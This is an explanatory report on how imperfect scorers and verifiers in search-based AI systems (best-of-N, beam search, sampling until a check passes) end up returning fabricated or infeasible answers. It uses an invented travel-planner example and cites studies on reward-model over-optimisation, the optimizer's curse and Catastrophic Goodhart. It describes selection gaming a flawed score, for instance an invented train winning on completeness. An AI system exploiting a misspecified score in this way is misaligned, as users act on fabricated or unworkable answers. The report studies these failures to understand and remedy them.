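# How imperfect scoring leads search-based AI systems to choose infeasible or fabricated answers

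## What is a search-based AI system, and where can its scoring go wrong?

A search-based AI system answers a question by producing several possible answers, rating them, and returning one that rates highly. Chess programs have worked this way for decades, comparing many lines of play before making a move. More recently, researchers have applied the same idea to large language models, which are programs that learn from text and write their answers a few letters at a time. Such a model often gives different answers when asked the same question twice, so asking many times and keeping the best answer can improve the result.

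A search-based AI system has three parts. A generator, usually a language model, proposes candidates, which may be whole answers or just the next step of one. A scorer rates or checks them. A search procedure decides how many candidates to draw, which unfinished ones to extend, and which finished one to return. The user sees only the returned answer, which may be wrong even when the generator also produced a correct one. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an example using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, on the MATH benchmark of competition problems. With enough samples, at least one was correct on 98% of the problems, but returning the most common answer got only about 43% right. Current models do far better on these problems, but the results show how large the gap can be between generating a correct answer and selecting it.

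### Forms of search

Best-of-N is the simplest form. The generator writes N complete answers, the scorer gives each a score, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 84.8% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, using this kind of search with a learned scoring model and the computing budget of 256 samples. Plain best-of-N always returns an answer, even if all N are wrong.

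A system can sample candidates until one passes a yes-or-no check, instead of giving each a numerical score. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) distinguishes ranking, which compares candidates with each other, from verification, which accepts or rejects each candidate against a criterion of correctness. If the system runs out of budget before accepting a candidate, it can abstain by returning no answer or reporting that it found none.

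Beam search scores answers while they are still unfinished. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) describes a version in which the generator writes K partial solutions, the scorer ranks them, and the search keeps the best b. The generator then writes K/b continuations of each, and the cycle repeats until b solutions are complete. If K is 64 and b is 8, the search permanently discards 56 partial solutions at every step.

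Tree search keeps more branches than beam search and can return to one it had left. Its best-known form, Monte Carlo tree search, generates trial continuations from a branch and uses the results to decide where to search next. *LATTS* (2025) describes an intermediate method, beam search with lookahead, which generates up to k further steps before scoring the current one. When k is zero, this is ordinary beam search, and with larger k it resembles tree search without the random exploration. The extra steps require more computation, and *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) leaves lookahead methods out of its comparison for that reason.

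A system that plans with a learned model of the world predicts what each action would lead to and scores the predicted result, so it can compare plans without carrying any of them out. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) gives an example from travel planning, where the predicted state after the agent picks a certain flight is $474 spent from a $1,700 budget, with $1,226 left. That work used the predictions as training data, but a planner would use each prediction as the starting point for the next. If one prediction is wrong, the scorer then rates a future that will not happen.

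### Kinds of scorer

For computer code, the usual scorer is a set of unit tests, small programs that run the candidate on chosen inputs and check the outputs against the expected ones. They miss any bug that those inputs don't trigger. A proof checker, which examines every inference in a proof written in a formal language, is much stricter. Stroebl and colleagues class it as an oracle, because a proof that passes is guaranteed to be correct. This report uses the more careful term "sound checker" for a checker that never accepts a candidate that violates the specification it was given. Most everyday tasks have no such specification.

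A reward model is a learned scorer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the common way to train one. People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Training then fits a function r so that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function that turns any number into a probability. The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every score would fit the data equally well. The scale therefore has no natural point above which an answer counts as true or workable, and the model can rank four bad plans without indicating that all four are bad.

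Other reward models learn from labels of right and wrong. An outcome reward model judges the finished answer, while a process reward model scores each step of the reasoning. Step labels are expensive, and *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) describes a widespread shortcut in which developers count a step as correct if a language model can reach the right final answer from it within a fixed number of attempts. This is close to a value function, which estimates the chance that an unfinished answer will end well. In principle, a step's correctness differs from its chance of ending well, since a correct step can lead nowhere and a clumsy one can be recoverable. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) therefore uses both signals during the search, with a verifier for the step just written and a longer-range value for what may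 follow.

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to assess whether an answer is correct or good. Sometimes the judge is the same model that generated the answer. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025), for example, Gemini 1.5 Pro checked its own candidates. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), a Llama judge is given the question, the proposed answer and the reference answer, so it can compare the two answers and reply yes or no. In a live search, no reference answer is available, and the judge has to work out whether the candidate is right without one.

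### A travel planner with four itineraries

In an invented example, a traveller wants to take a day trip by train from Arden to the coastal town of Corvale, visit the museum, and be home by ten. The generator writes four itineraries. The scorer gives each up to five points for completeness (how much of the day is filled) and up to five for fluency.

| Itinerary | What it proposes | Completeness | Fluency | Total |
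|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | Two real trains with 25 minutes to change at Belmont; museum, lunch, one empty hour | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| B, impossible connection | Two real trains, with four minutes to cross Belmont from one station to another; museum, lunch, harbour walk | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| C, invented train | A direct express that is not in any timetable; museum, lunch, boat tour, dinner | 5 | 4 | 9 |
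| D, dull but valid | The same trains as A; museum, then straight home | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The planner returns C, and would return B if C were removed. A and D would both get the traveller to the museum and back, but they rank third and last.

The itineraries rank in this order because breaking a constraint can raise the score. Itinerary A has an empty hour because it follows the real train timetable. An itinerary that ignores the timetable can close that gap and score higher. A planner that generated four hundred itineraries would have more of these infeasible, high-scoring options to choose from. This is called over-optimisation, which means selecting so hard on a score that the score rises while true quality stalls or falls.

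Three faults can lead a planner to a bad itinerary. The one here is reward misspecification, in which the score measures the wrong thing. Even if the scorer rated completeness and fluency perfectly, itinerary C would still score highest, because neither depends on whether the express exists.

The developer could then add a check that every train is in the timetable and every connection leaves enough time. But if the check's data treat Belmont as a single station, four minutes looks like enough, so C fails and B passes. This error is an example of verifier weakness, which means that the score measures the right thing but does so inaccurately.

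If the generator had written only B and C, no scorer could have picked a good candidate, because the search would not have reached one. At best, the scorer could have rejected both and let the planner abstain.

In a real system, the causes are harder to tell apart. Liu and colleagues write the true value of an answer as the learned reward plus an error term, u = r̂ + ε, where ε includes the error from both a wrong target and a noisy measurement. They point out that the average of ε is not very informative, because the search picks an answer for its high score, and the error at that answer can be large even when the scorer is accurate on most others. Separating the two causes still helps in choosing a fix. Better data about Belmont would correct the weak connection check, but rating fluency more carefully would not have removed the invented express.

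The causes of a failure to reach a good candidate are easier to separate, at least in experiments. Yu and colleagues attributed a failed beam search to the generator if, at some step, none of the partial solutions could still lead to the right answer, and to selection if such a partial solution existed but the scorer ranked it too low to be kept. Selection accounted for most failures in their tests, which used two 7-billion-parameter models on school and competition mathematics. In step-by-step search, then, the scorer can cause the right answer to be missing from the final candidates by ranking a partial solution that leads to it too low early on.

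Itineraries B and C also fail in different ways. B is infeasible because it includes an impossible connection and so can't be carried out, even though everything in it is real. C is fabricated because it presents an invented train as a real one. A lookup can catch the invented train, but catching the impossible connection requires a calculation. Language models make both mistakes. *Iti-Validator* (2025) found that GPT-4o-mini and Gemini produced some itineraries that allowed far too little time for certain flights and others that included flights that don't exist.

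Some benchmarks merge fabrication and infeasibility. *TripTailor* (2025), for example, counts a plan with hallucinated details as infeasible. *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores them separately with fixed rules. It tested 15 agents on planning trips in a synthetic database. GPT-5.6 invented nothing on 94.9% of tasks and met the opening-hours and travel-time rules on 86.3%. DeepSeek-V3.2 invented nothing on 94.6% but met the timing rules on only 14.1%. These results suggest that separate scoring is better, because a merged score would have hidden that the two agents differed greatly on timing but hardly at all on invention. Each agent submitted one plan per task, so the figures describe the plans a search would have to choose from, before any selection.

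One fault can also turn into the other. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) noted in *TravelPlanner* that when their database had no transport or attractions for a city, the agents of that time typically either invented something or gave no answer. A lookup can also mislead if the record behind it is wrong. *ATLAS* (2025), which plans trips with live web search, had to add a measure of its own because the search agent could hallucinate the search results. A scorer that compared C with such results might find the express listed.

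### Counting a verifier's errors

A verifier that says yes or no can be wrong in two directions. Suppose it sees 100 candidates, of which 40 are correct.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct candidates | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Wrong candidates | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 48 | 52 | 100 |

The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong candidates that the verifier accepts, here 12 of 60, or 20%. The false rejection rate is the share of correct candidates that it rejects, 4 of 40, or 10%. Precision is the share of accepted candidates that are correct, 36 of 48, or 75%.

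Precision depends on the generator as well as on the verifier's two error rates. If the same verifier checks a harder batch, with 10 correct candidates and 90 wrong ones, it accepts 9 of the correct ones and 18 of the wrong ones, and precision drops to 33%. In general, precision is p(1 − β) / (p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α), where p is the share of correct candidates, α is the false acceptance rate and β is the false rejection rate. Precision is also the highest accuracy a system can reach by sampling candidates until one passes the check.

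*Bounded Loops* (2026) calls for reporting both the false acceptance rate and the false rejection rate, because a useless check that rejects everything has a false acceptance rate of zero. *VerifierBench* (2026) found such checks when it tested checking programs that language models write for agent tasks. In runs with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, between 68 and 75 of the 222 programs in each test condition rejected every case, good or bad, and these programs produced over 93% of all false rejections.

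Stroebl and colleagues had earlier considered false rejections less serious than false acceptances, because the system can draw another answer after a false rejection, while a false acceptance ends the search on a wrong answer. They allowed that a verifier might reject every correct solution, but thought it unclear whether this happens in practice. It apparently does happen with checkers written by a model, and drawing again is useless in those cases.

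False rejections also have simpler causes. V and colleagues mention rule-based checkers that fail to treat "2 hours" and "120 minutes" as the same answer.

Coverage is the probability that at least one of the candidates drawn is correct, and it does not depend on the verifier. If each draw is independently correct with probability p, coverage after N draws is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Using an average success rate across problems as p usually overestimates coverage. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a MATH problem 27% of the time on average, which would give 96% coverage after ten draws if all problems were equally hard. Iyengar calculates 61% from the success rates on the individual problems, which is lower because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128.

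### Search inside one long answer

The description so far assumes that we can identify the candidates and their scores. A single model that reasons at length before answering may also be searching informally, in which case it generates the candidates, scores them and runs the search itself. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) calls this internal scaling, as opposed to external methods that sample many answers or steer with a reward model. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released with visible reasoning, Anthropic described it as exploring many branches of an argument and checking answers two or three times.

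This kind of search is much harder to observe. There is no list of rejected candidates with their scores, so nobody can fill in a table like the one above. The written reasoning is only a partial substitute because, according to Anthropic, models very often base decisions on factors they leave out of it. The travel planner's records would show that itinerary A lost to C by two points, whereas a model reasoning in text might reject A and give a reason that had no part in the decision.

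## Why does searching harder turn up answers that the scorer overrates?

As in the travel example, drawing more candidates gives a search more overrated answers to choose from. Machine translation supplied an extreme early case.

### The empty translation

A neural translation model gives a probability to every possible next word. The score of a whole translation is the sum of the logarithms of its word probabilities, so the same model both generates and scores translations. There are too many possible translations to list, so translation systems usually relied on beam search, which keeps only a few unfinished translations at a time, perhaps ten. Beam search often misses the translation with the highest score.

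For *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (2019), Stahlberg and Byrne wrote a program that always finds the highest-scoring translation. Every word has a probability below 1, so its logarithm is negative, and the score can only fall as a translation gets longer. The program can therefore abandon an unfinished translation once its score drops below that of the best complete one so far. They used it to translate 2,169 English sentences into German and compared the results with those of beam search with a beam of ten and greedy search, which takes the most probable word each time. They measured quality by BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100.

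| Search | BLEU | Missed the highest-scoring translation | Returned nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of ten | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For just over half of the sentences, the translation with the highest score contained no words at all. Weaker searches did better because they failed to find it. An empty translation's score depends only on the probability of stopping immediately, while a thirty-word translation's score multiplies thirty probabilities together. If each of them is 0.8, the product is about 0.1%, so the empty translation scores higher whenever the model gives an immediate stop a higher probability than that. The problem was worst for long sentences, and above 40 tokens (words or pieces of words), the empty translation scored highest almost every time.

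Stahlberg and Byrne also tried to repair the score. When they excluded translations shorter than a quarter of the source sentence, many of the top-scoring translations were still only 0.3 to 0.5 times the source's length. Dividing the score by the length of the translation gave top-scoring translations of about the right length. But exact search with this adjusted score still did worse than an ordinary beam search of width ten with the original score. On the 48% of the test set used for this comparison, exact search reached a BLEU of 36.4, against 37.0 for beam search.

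On at least one task, neural models score whole answers well enough that searching harder does no harm. *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection* (Forster, Meister and Cotterell, 2021) studied a task in which the model has to produce the right form of a word, such as *Brüder* as the genitive plural of the German *Bruder*. Across 90 languages, the highest-scoring output of a Transformer, the type of network that Stahlberg and Byrne used, was never empty. Exact search got 90.37% of the forms right and greedy search 90.34%, so searching harder made almost no difference.

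Forster and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the difference, without deciding between them. One is that a sentence has many good translations, which share the probability, whereas a word usually has one correct form. The other is that translation may need far more training data than anyone has. Results from a second type of model they tested give some support to the second explanation. The model's highest-scoring output was empty for 2% of words overall, but for 81% in Zarma, a language with 56 training examples.

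### The optimiser's curse

A search can overrate its winner even when the scorer has no systematic bias like the translation model's bias towards short output. Suppose a scorer's errors are random and average out to zero. Its score for a candidate picked in advance is then right on average, but the winner's score is too high on average, because a candidate is more likely to win when its error happens to be positive. The decision researchers James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006.

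If ten candidates are equally good and the scorer's errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the highest score is about 1.5 too high on average. With a hundred candidates, it is about 2.5 too high.

Candidates usually differ in quality, so a high score partly reflects true quality. Suppose a candidate's score is S = V + X, where V is its true quality, X is the scorer's error, and the two are independent standard normal variables. A candidate with score s then has an expected true quality of s/2.

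| Candidates drawn | Winner's average score | Winner's average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

With errors like these, searching harder always improves the quality of the answer, but it raises the score more, so the gap between them keeps growing.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give the general rule in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. If an answer's score is its true quality V plus an independent error X, and both are normally distributed with mean 0, then its expected quality is the score multiplied by Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)), where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. When the errors have three times the standard deviation of true quality, this fraction is one tenth. If true quality has a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring of 100 candidates then scores about 7.9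 on average, but its true quality averages about 0.8.

A developer who knows these variances can correct the winner's score. In the first example, the correction halves every score, which leaves the ranking unchanged, so the same candidate wins. The correction changes the choice only if the scorer is less reliable for some candidates than for others. For example, a score of 3 with an error variance of 9 implies an expected quality of 0.3, while a score of 1 with an error variance of 1 implies 0.5. Best-of-N picks the first candidate, although the second has the higher expected quality.

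The worst case is a scorer that is least reliable on bad answers. Bad answers then have the most widely scattered scores, so they supply most of the extremely high ones. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that best-of-N can in this case do worse than picking a candidate at random, even when the scorer's errors are normally distributed. In one of the paper's simulations where this happened, the scorer's rank accuracy, a measure of how well it orders candidates overall, was still 0.83.

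### Light and heavy tails

Even when the errors are independent of quality, harder search can stop helping if very large errors are common enough. How common they are depends on the tail of the error distribution. The normal distribution has a light tail, so an error above 2 occurs about once in 44 draws and an error above 4 only about once in 32,000. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom has a heavy tail, and an error above 4 occurs about once in 71 draws. The Laplace distribution is the borderline case because its tail shrinks exactly exponentially.

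Suppose half of all candidates are correct, with a true quality of 1, and half are wrong, with a true quality of 0. The scorer adds an error drawn from one of these distributions (the Laplace one has scale 1). For each distribution, the table gives the chance that a candidate with a given score is correct.

| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Student's t errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
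| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 73% | 52% |

With Student's t errors, a score of 2 is better evidence of a correct answer than a score of 50. A candidate needs an enormous error to reach 50 whether its true quality is 0 or 1, so a score of 50 barely helps distinguish the two. Gui and colleagues prove that best-of-N follows the same three patterns when true quality has an upper limit and the errors are independent of true quality. As N grows, the winner's quality approaches the maximum with normal errors, levels off with Laplace errors, and returns to the generator's average with heavy-tailed errors.

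Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, had already proved a similar result without an upper limit on quality. They consider all candidates whose score is at least t, and raise t to represent a harder search. The average true quality of these candidates, E[V | V + X ≥ t], falls back to the ordinary average E[V] as t grows without limit, if four conditions hold:

- True quality and error are independent.
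- True quality has a finite average.
- The error is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. For two independent errors, the chance that their sum exceeds x approaches twice the chance that a single one does, because one extreme error is nearly always responsible.
- The tail of true quality is sufficiently lighter than the tail of the error. For some power p above 1, t^p × P(V > t) / P(X > t) must go to zero.

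All the gain from searching disappears in this limit, although the scores keep rising. The paper's title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Kwa and colleagues also prove that, by contrast, if quality has no upper bound and the tail of the error X is so light that P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows, the average quality of the selected candidates grows without bound.

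These results describe what happens as the number of candidates grows without bound, and a real search may never come near that limit. Gui and colleagues simulated best-of-N with up to 512 candidates and errors drawn from various Student's t distributions. With six or fewer degrees of freedom, quality rose and then clearly fell at every level of correlation between score and quality that they tried. With 30 degrees of freedom, where the tail is much closer to normal, quality was still rising at 512 candidates, though in theory it must eventually fall too.

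Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models of the time, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. It was less clear whether its scores for strings of random tokens were heavy-tailed. A program that searched for overrated text found nothing dramatic. Its best result scored 2.2, compared with 0.3 for Llama's usual output, and Llama would almost never write that text.

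This is only partly reassuring, because light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them. The theorems above also assume that error is independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues think is probably false in practice. It is false in the travel example, where the invented express raises the itinerary's score and makes the itinerary useless.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Researchers compare searches of different strength by measuring how far selection moves the returned answers from what the generator would normally write. They usually use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability after selection to its probability before.

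For best-of-N this has a simple formula. Rank everything the generator might write by score, and let u be an answer's position, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere, while the best of N draws has density N·u^(N−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density, log N + (N − 1) × (average of log u). Under best-of-N, the average of log u is −1/N, so:

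KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

With natural logarithms, this is 1.4 for 10 candidates, 3.6 for 100 and 5.9 for 1,000. Each further tenfold increase in candidates adds only about 2.3.

Gao and colleagues measured how true quality changes along this scale. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, as the standard for true quality. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and used the labels to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then ran best-of-N with the smaller models as scorers and scored the winners with the gold model.

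The gold score first rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where R is the gain in gold score over a single draw, α describes the initial gain and β how quickly over-optimisation eats into it. They chose this formula from runs with up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted a run with up to 60,000.

The curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Because KL grows with the logarithm of N, the curve falls slowly as N increases. If the best N were 100, for example, the search would need about 5 million candidates to do as badly as a single draw.

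Larger reward models and more training data both raised the gold score that selection could reach. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Generator size mattered less than one might expect. A generator with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues point out that independent normal noise cannot explain the fall, because true quality would then always rise with the score. Either the errors had some other distribution or something else caused the fall. Their gold model was also a learned scorer, built on the same GPT-3 architecture as the small ones. If the small models shared some of its errors, the experiment could not detect them, and people might have noticed a decline before the gold score fell.

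*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026) repeats this kind of experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and scorers of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. It finds that performance grows roughly as the square root of min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the KL divergence allowed in the search. Once K passes a level set by log M, more searching brings no gain without more data. Raising that level takes far more data, because doubling log M means squaring M, for example from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million. The law fits both best-of-N and a method that shifts the generator's probabilities towards high scores, with R² between 97% and 99%.

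A search can be unsafe even when its KL divergence is small. Kwa and colleagues prove that when scores are heavy-tailed, a generator can reach any average score while keeping its KL divergence close to zero, by very rarely producing an extremely overrated answer.

### A rare bad answer

Best-of-N can go wrong even if the scorer is nearly perfect. Suppose a generator writes a correct answer 30% of the time, an ordinary wrong answer 69.9% of the time, and one particular bad answer 0.1% of the time. The scorer ranks every correct answer above every ordinary wrong one, but it gives the bad answer the highest score. The search returns the bad answer if it appears in any of the N draws, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999^N.

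| Candidates drawn | Search returns the bad answer | Search returns a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 30% |
| 10 | 1% | 96% |
| 16 | 1.6% | 98% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 37% |

The first few candidates help a great deal because the search soon draws a correct answer. After about 16 candidates, it almost certainly has one, and each further draw mainly adds another chance of finding the bad answer. An ordinary test of the scorer would probably miss the problem because it affects only one answer in a thousand. Liu and colleagues add that the answers optimisation selects may have been rare or absent in the reward model's training data.

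Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out how much damage such errors can do in general. They measure the quality of a reward model by its average squared error on the generator's ordinary answers,

ε² = E[(r̂(y) − r*(y))²]

where r̂(y) is the score of answer y and r*(y) its true value. In the example, if the scorer is off by 1 on the bad answer and almost exact on the rest, ε² is about 0.001 and ε about 0.03.

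They also need a measure of how hard it is to get good answers out of the generator, which they call the coverage coefficient, C. It is different from coverage meaning the chance that at least one candidate is correct. C compares the generator with an ideal rule for answering. It is the probability that the rule gives an answer divided by the probability that the generator gives it, averaged over the answers that the rule returns. For example, suppose the generator produces answers from a certain group 1% of the time. If the ideal rule returns only answers from that group, with the same relative frequencies, C is 100.

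Their first theorem applies to every method that draws answers and uses their scores and probabilities. For any such method and any C of at least 16 that the generator allows, there is a case in which the method falls short of the ideal rule by at least ¼√(Cε²). If true values lie between 0 and 1, ε is 0.05 and C is 100, the shortfall is at least 0.125. More computation can't remove it, because the scores lack the necessary information.

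Best-of-N can do worse than this. Leaving out constants, and again with values between 0 and 1, Huang and colleagues show that its shortfall is at most about

C·log(1/ε)/N + √(Nε²)

As N grows, the first term shrinks because the search is more likely to draw a good answer, but the second term grows. Best-of-N makes any answer at most N times as likely as it is in a single draw, so it can raise the average squared error by at most a factor of N. In the example, drawing ten candidates raises the probability of choosing the rare bad answer from 0.1% to about 1%, almost the full factor of ten.

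That is only an upper limit, but they also construct cases where the shortfall does grow as √(Nε²), up to logarithmic factors. In those cases, drawing more candidates past a certain point makes the result worse. A well-chosen N balances the two terms, but in the worst cases the shortfall still shrinks only as ε^(2/3), while the best possible method achieves ε. If ε is 0.001, the shortfalls are 0.01 and 0.001 respectively, ignoring constants.

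However, best-of-N with the right N comes close to the best possible result if the ideal rule never makes any answer more than a fixed number of times as probable as the generator does. The ideal rule meets this condition in the example where it keeps the relative frequencies within a group. For long answers with many degrees of quality, Huang and colleagues expect the largest ratio between the two probabilities to be far greater than the average one, so this exception would help little.

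They also saw accuracy rise and then fall in practice as N grew, when an open reward model scored answers to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. This happened with several generators, while the reward model's score kept rising. The best N is hard to find in advance, and they note that it may be impossible to know for an individual question. They propose a more pessimistic selection method, which a later section covers among the remedies.

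### Does it matter how one counts failures?

Block, who co-wrote that analysis, has since co-written a partial defence of best-of-N. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) object to both the squared error and the average true value. Multiplying every score by ten changes the squared error but not which candidate wins. And most reward models are trained on data in which people only say which of two answers they prefer, so nobody observes a true numerical value.

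They instead use the win rate, which is the chance that the returned answer is better than a fresh draw from the generator, with a tie counting as half. They measure the scorer's error by how often its ranking of two ordinary answers differs from the true one. Under these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is statistically optimal up to a logarithmic factor, so no other method that works from samples and scores can guarantee a much better win rate.

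The two results do not contradict each other, because they count failures differently. The hard cases for best-of-N in the earlier analysis depend on rare answers whose true value differs greatly from their score. Such answers can have a large effect on an average but little effect on the win rate, which counts every loss equally. If two itineraries both lose their comparisons, one that leaves the traveller stranded lowers the win rate no more than one that causes a minor inconvenience.

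When answers are either right or wrong, the average true value and the win rate are equivalent, and a well-tuned best-of-N is optimal in both papers. Their results differ for tasks where quality comes in degrees, such as advice, planning or open-ended writing. Which measure is better for those tasks depends on how the answers will be used. A win rate may be fine for picking the nicer of two harmless replies, but it doesn't reflect how much harm a rare fabricated answer does when someone acts on it.

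Sriraman and Block also accept that best-of-N can still over-optimise. Their upper limit on its shortfall contains the term N·ε·log(1/ε), where ε is now the rate of disagreement about pairs. This term grows even faster with N than the corresponding term for average value. The defence therefore covers best-of-N only with a suitable N, which users still have to find.

### When does the decline begin in practice?

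Gui and colleagues looked for the decline in real sets of candidates. Using the ranking by score described above, they calculated the share of correct answers at each position u. The accuracy of best-of-N is the average of these shares weighted by N·u^(N−1), which puts more weight on the top of the ranking as N grows. With 64 candidates, the winner has a 47% chance of coming from the top 1% of scores. Accuracy can fall as N grows only if some higher-scoring answers are correct less often than lower-scoring ones.

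In tests on mathematics, this problem mostly did not appear. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, wrote 256 answers to each problem in GSM8K and in MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and four reward models scored them. When the reward models saw the question and answer in the usual format, none showed a statistically supported decline as the number of answers increased to 256.

One reward model, Tulu-3 8B, did fail on MATH-500 when it saw only the answers. Accuracy peaked at four candidates and had fallen 6 percentage points by 256 candidates. Showing only the answers also changed the usual conversation format, which may have mattered more than the missing question. When the researchers hid the question but kept that format, the decline was too small to distinguish from chance.

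They then turned to public data with 32 answers per question from four generators, covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction-following and code. Thirteen reward models on five tasks gave 65 combinations. In six of these, the top eighth of scores contained a smaller share of correct answers than the whole set did, and all six were on MBPP+, a set of short programming problems. Four of the six showed a clear loss:

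| Reward model | Best number of candidates | Accuracy lost by N = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 1 | 7.6 points |
| Starling-7B | 1 | 16.5 points |
| InternLM2-7B | 1 | 17.1 points |

With three of these scorers, picking the highest-scored program from any number of candidates was worse than taking the first program the generator wrote. This was true even of Nemotron-340B, which is many times larger than the others. Where these reward models failed, they overrated wrong programs so often that the harm appeared with the second or third candidate, not only after hundreds of draws had turned up a rare bad answer. In the other 59 combinations, programs with scores in the top eighth were no worse than average.

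A developer may not need a special test to find such failures. Gui and colleagues checked how well different measurements predicted whether a limit on N would help on fresh data. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, predictions based on the accuracy of the top-scoring answers scored 0.98, and those based on ordinary rank accuracy scored 0.97, a difference within the margin of error. The first measurement also indicates the N at which the failures start.

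These results are recent, but the answers and most of the reward models date from 2024, so current systems may fail at a different rate. The curves also average over many questions, so they can rise while accuracy on some questions falls.

Testing a scorer with few candidates reveals little about how it will perform with many. Gui and colleagues prove that if two scorers differ only in the top share δ of scores, their accuracy when choosing among N candidates can differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^N. A fault confined to the top thousandth of scores can lower accuracy by at most about 3 percentage points with 32 candidates, 23 points with 256, and 63 points with 1,000. A developer who saw accuracy still rising at 32 candidates could not rule out a collapse at 1,000.

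## How far can one trust sampling until a check is passed?

Best-of-N picks the candidate with the highest score, so it tends to select the candidates that the scorer overrates most. A system that returns the first candidate to pass a yes-or-no check avoids this, and a larger budget never lowers its chance of success on any single question. But its success rate does stop rising, often while the generator is still producing new correct answers.

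### The ceiling on success

Suppose each sample for a question is correct with probability p. The verifier accepts a correct sample with probability t, the true acceptance rate (1 minus the false rejection rate), and a wrong one with probability f, the false acceptance rate. A sample is then both correct and accepted with probability a = tp. The overall probability that the verifier accepts a sample is s = a + f(1 − p).

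The system draws up to N samples and returns the first that the verifier accepts. The verifier rejects all N with probability (1 − s)^N, so the system returns something with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N. Whichever attempt produced it, the returned answer is correct with probability a/s. Multiplying the two gives:

success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Iyengar proves that the formula also holds if the system draws all N samples and picks at random among the accepted ones. In the proof, each candidate has a random arrival time, so a random pick is equivalent to taking the earliest accepted one. As N grows, the probability of success approaches but never exceeds a/s, the verifier's precision on this question.

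Suppose 5% of samples are correct (p), and the check passes 95% of correct samples (t) and 5% of wrong ones (f). Then 4.75% of all samples are correct and pass, and another 4.75% are wrong and pass, so only 50% of the samples that pass are correct (a/s).

| Samples | Coverage | Returns a correct answer | Returns a wrong answer | Returns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 91% |
| 5 | 23% | 20% | 20% | 61% |
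| 20 | 64% | 43% | 43% | 14% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% | 50% | under 0.1% |

In every row, half of the returned answers are wrong. Taking more samples makes the system answer more often but doesn't make its answers more reliable. With 100 samples, the generator has almost certainly written a correct answer, but the system still returns a wrong one half the time.

The effect of false acceptances is easy to miss when the sampling budget is small. With five samples, a verifier with the same t and no false acceptances would succeed 22% of the time, only two percentage points more than this one. Iyengar shows that false acceptances can lower the success rate by at most N × f, which is small when N is small.

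The ceiling depends on p and on the ratio of t to f. In the example, increasing t to 100% would raise the ceiling only from 50% to 51%, while cutting f to 0.5% would raise it to 91%. A false acceptance rate of 5% is high if the generator is right only 5% of the time.

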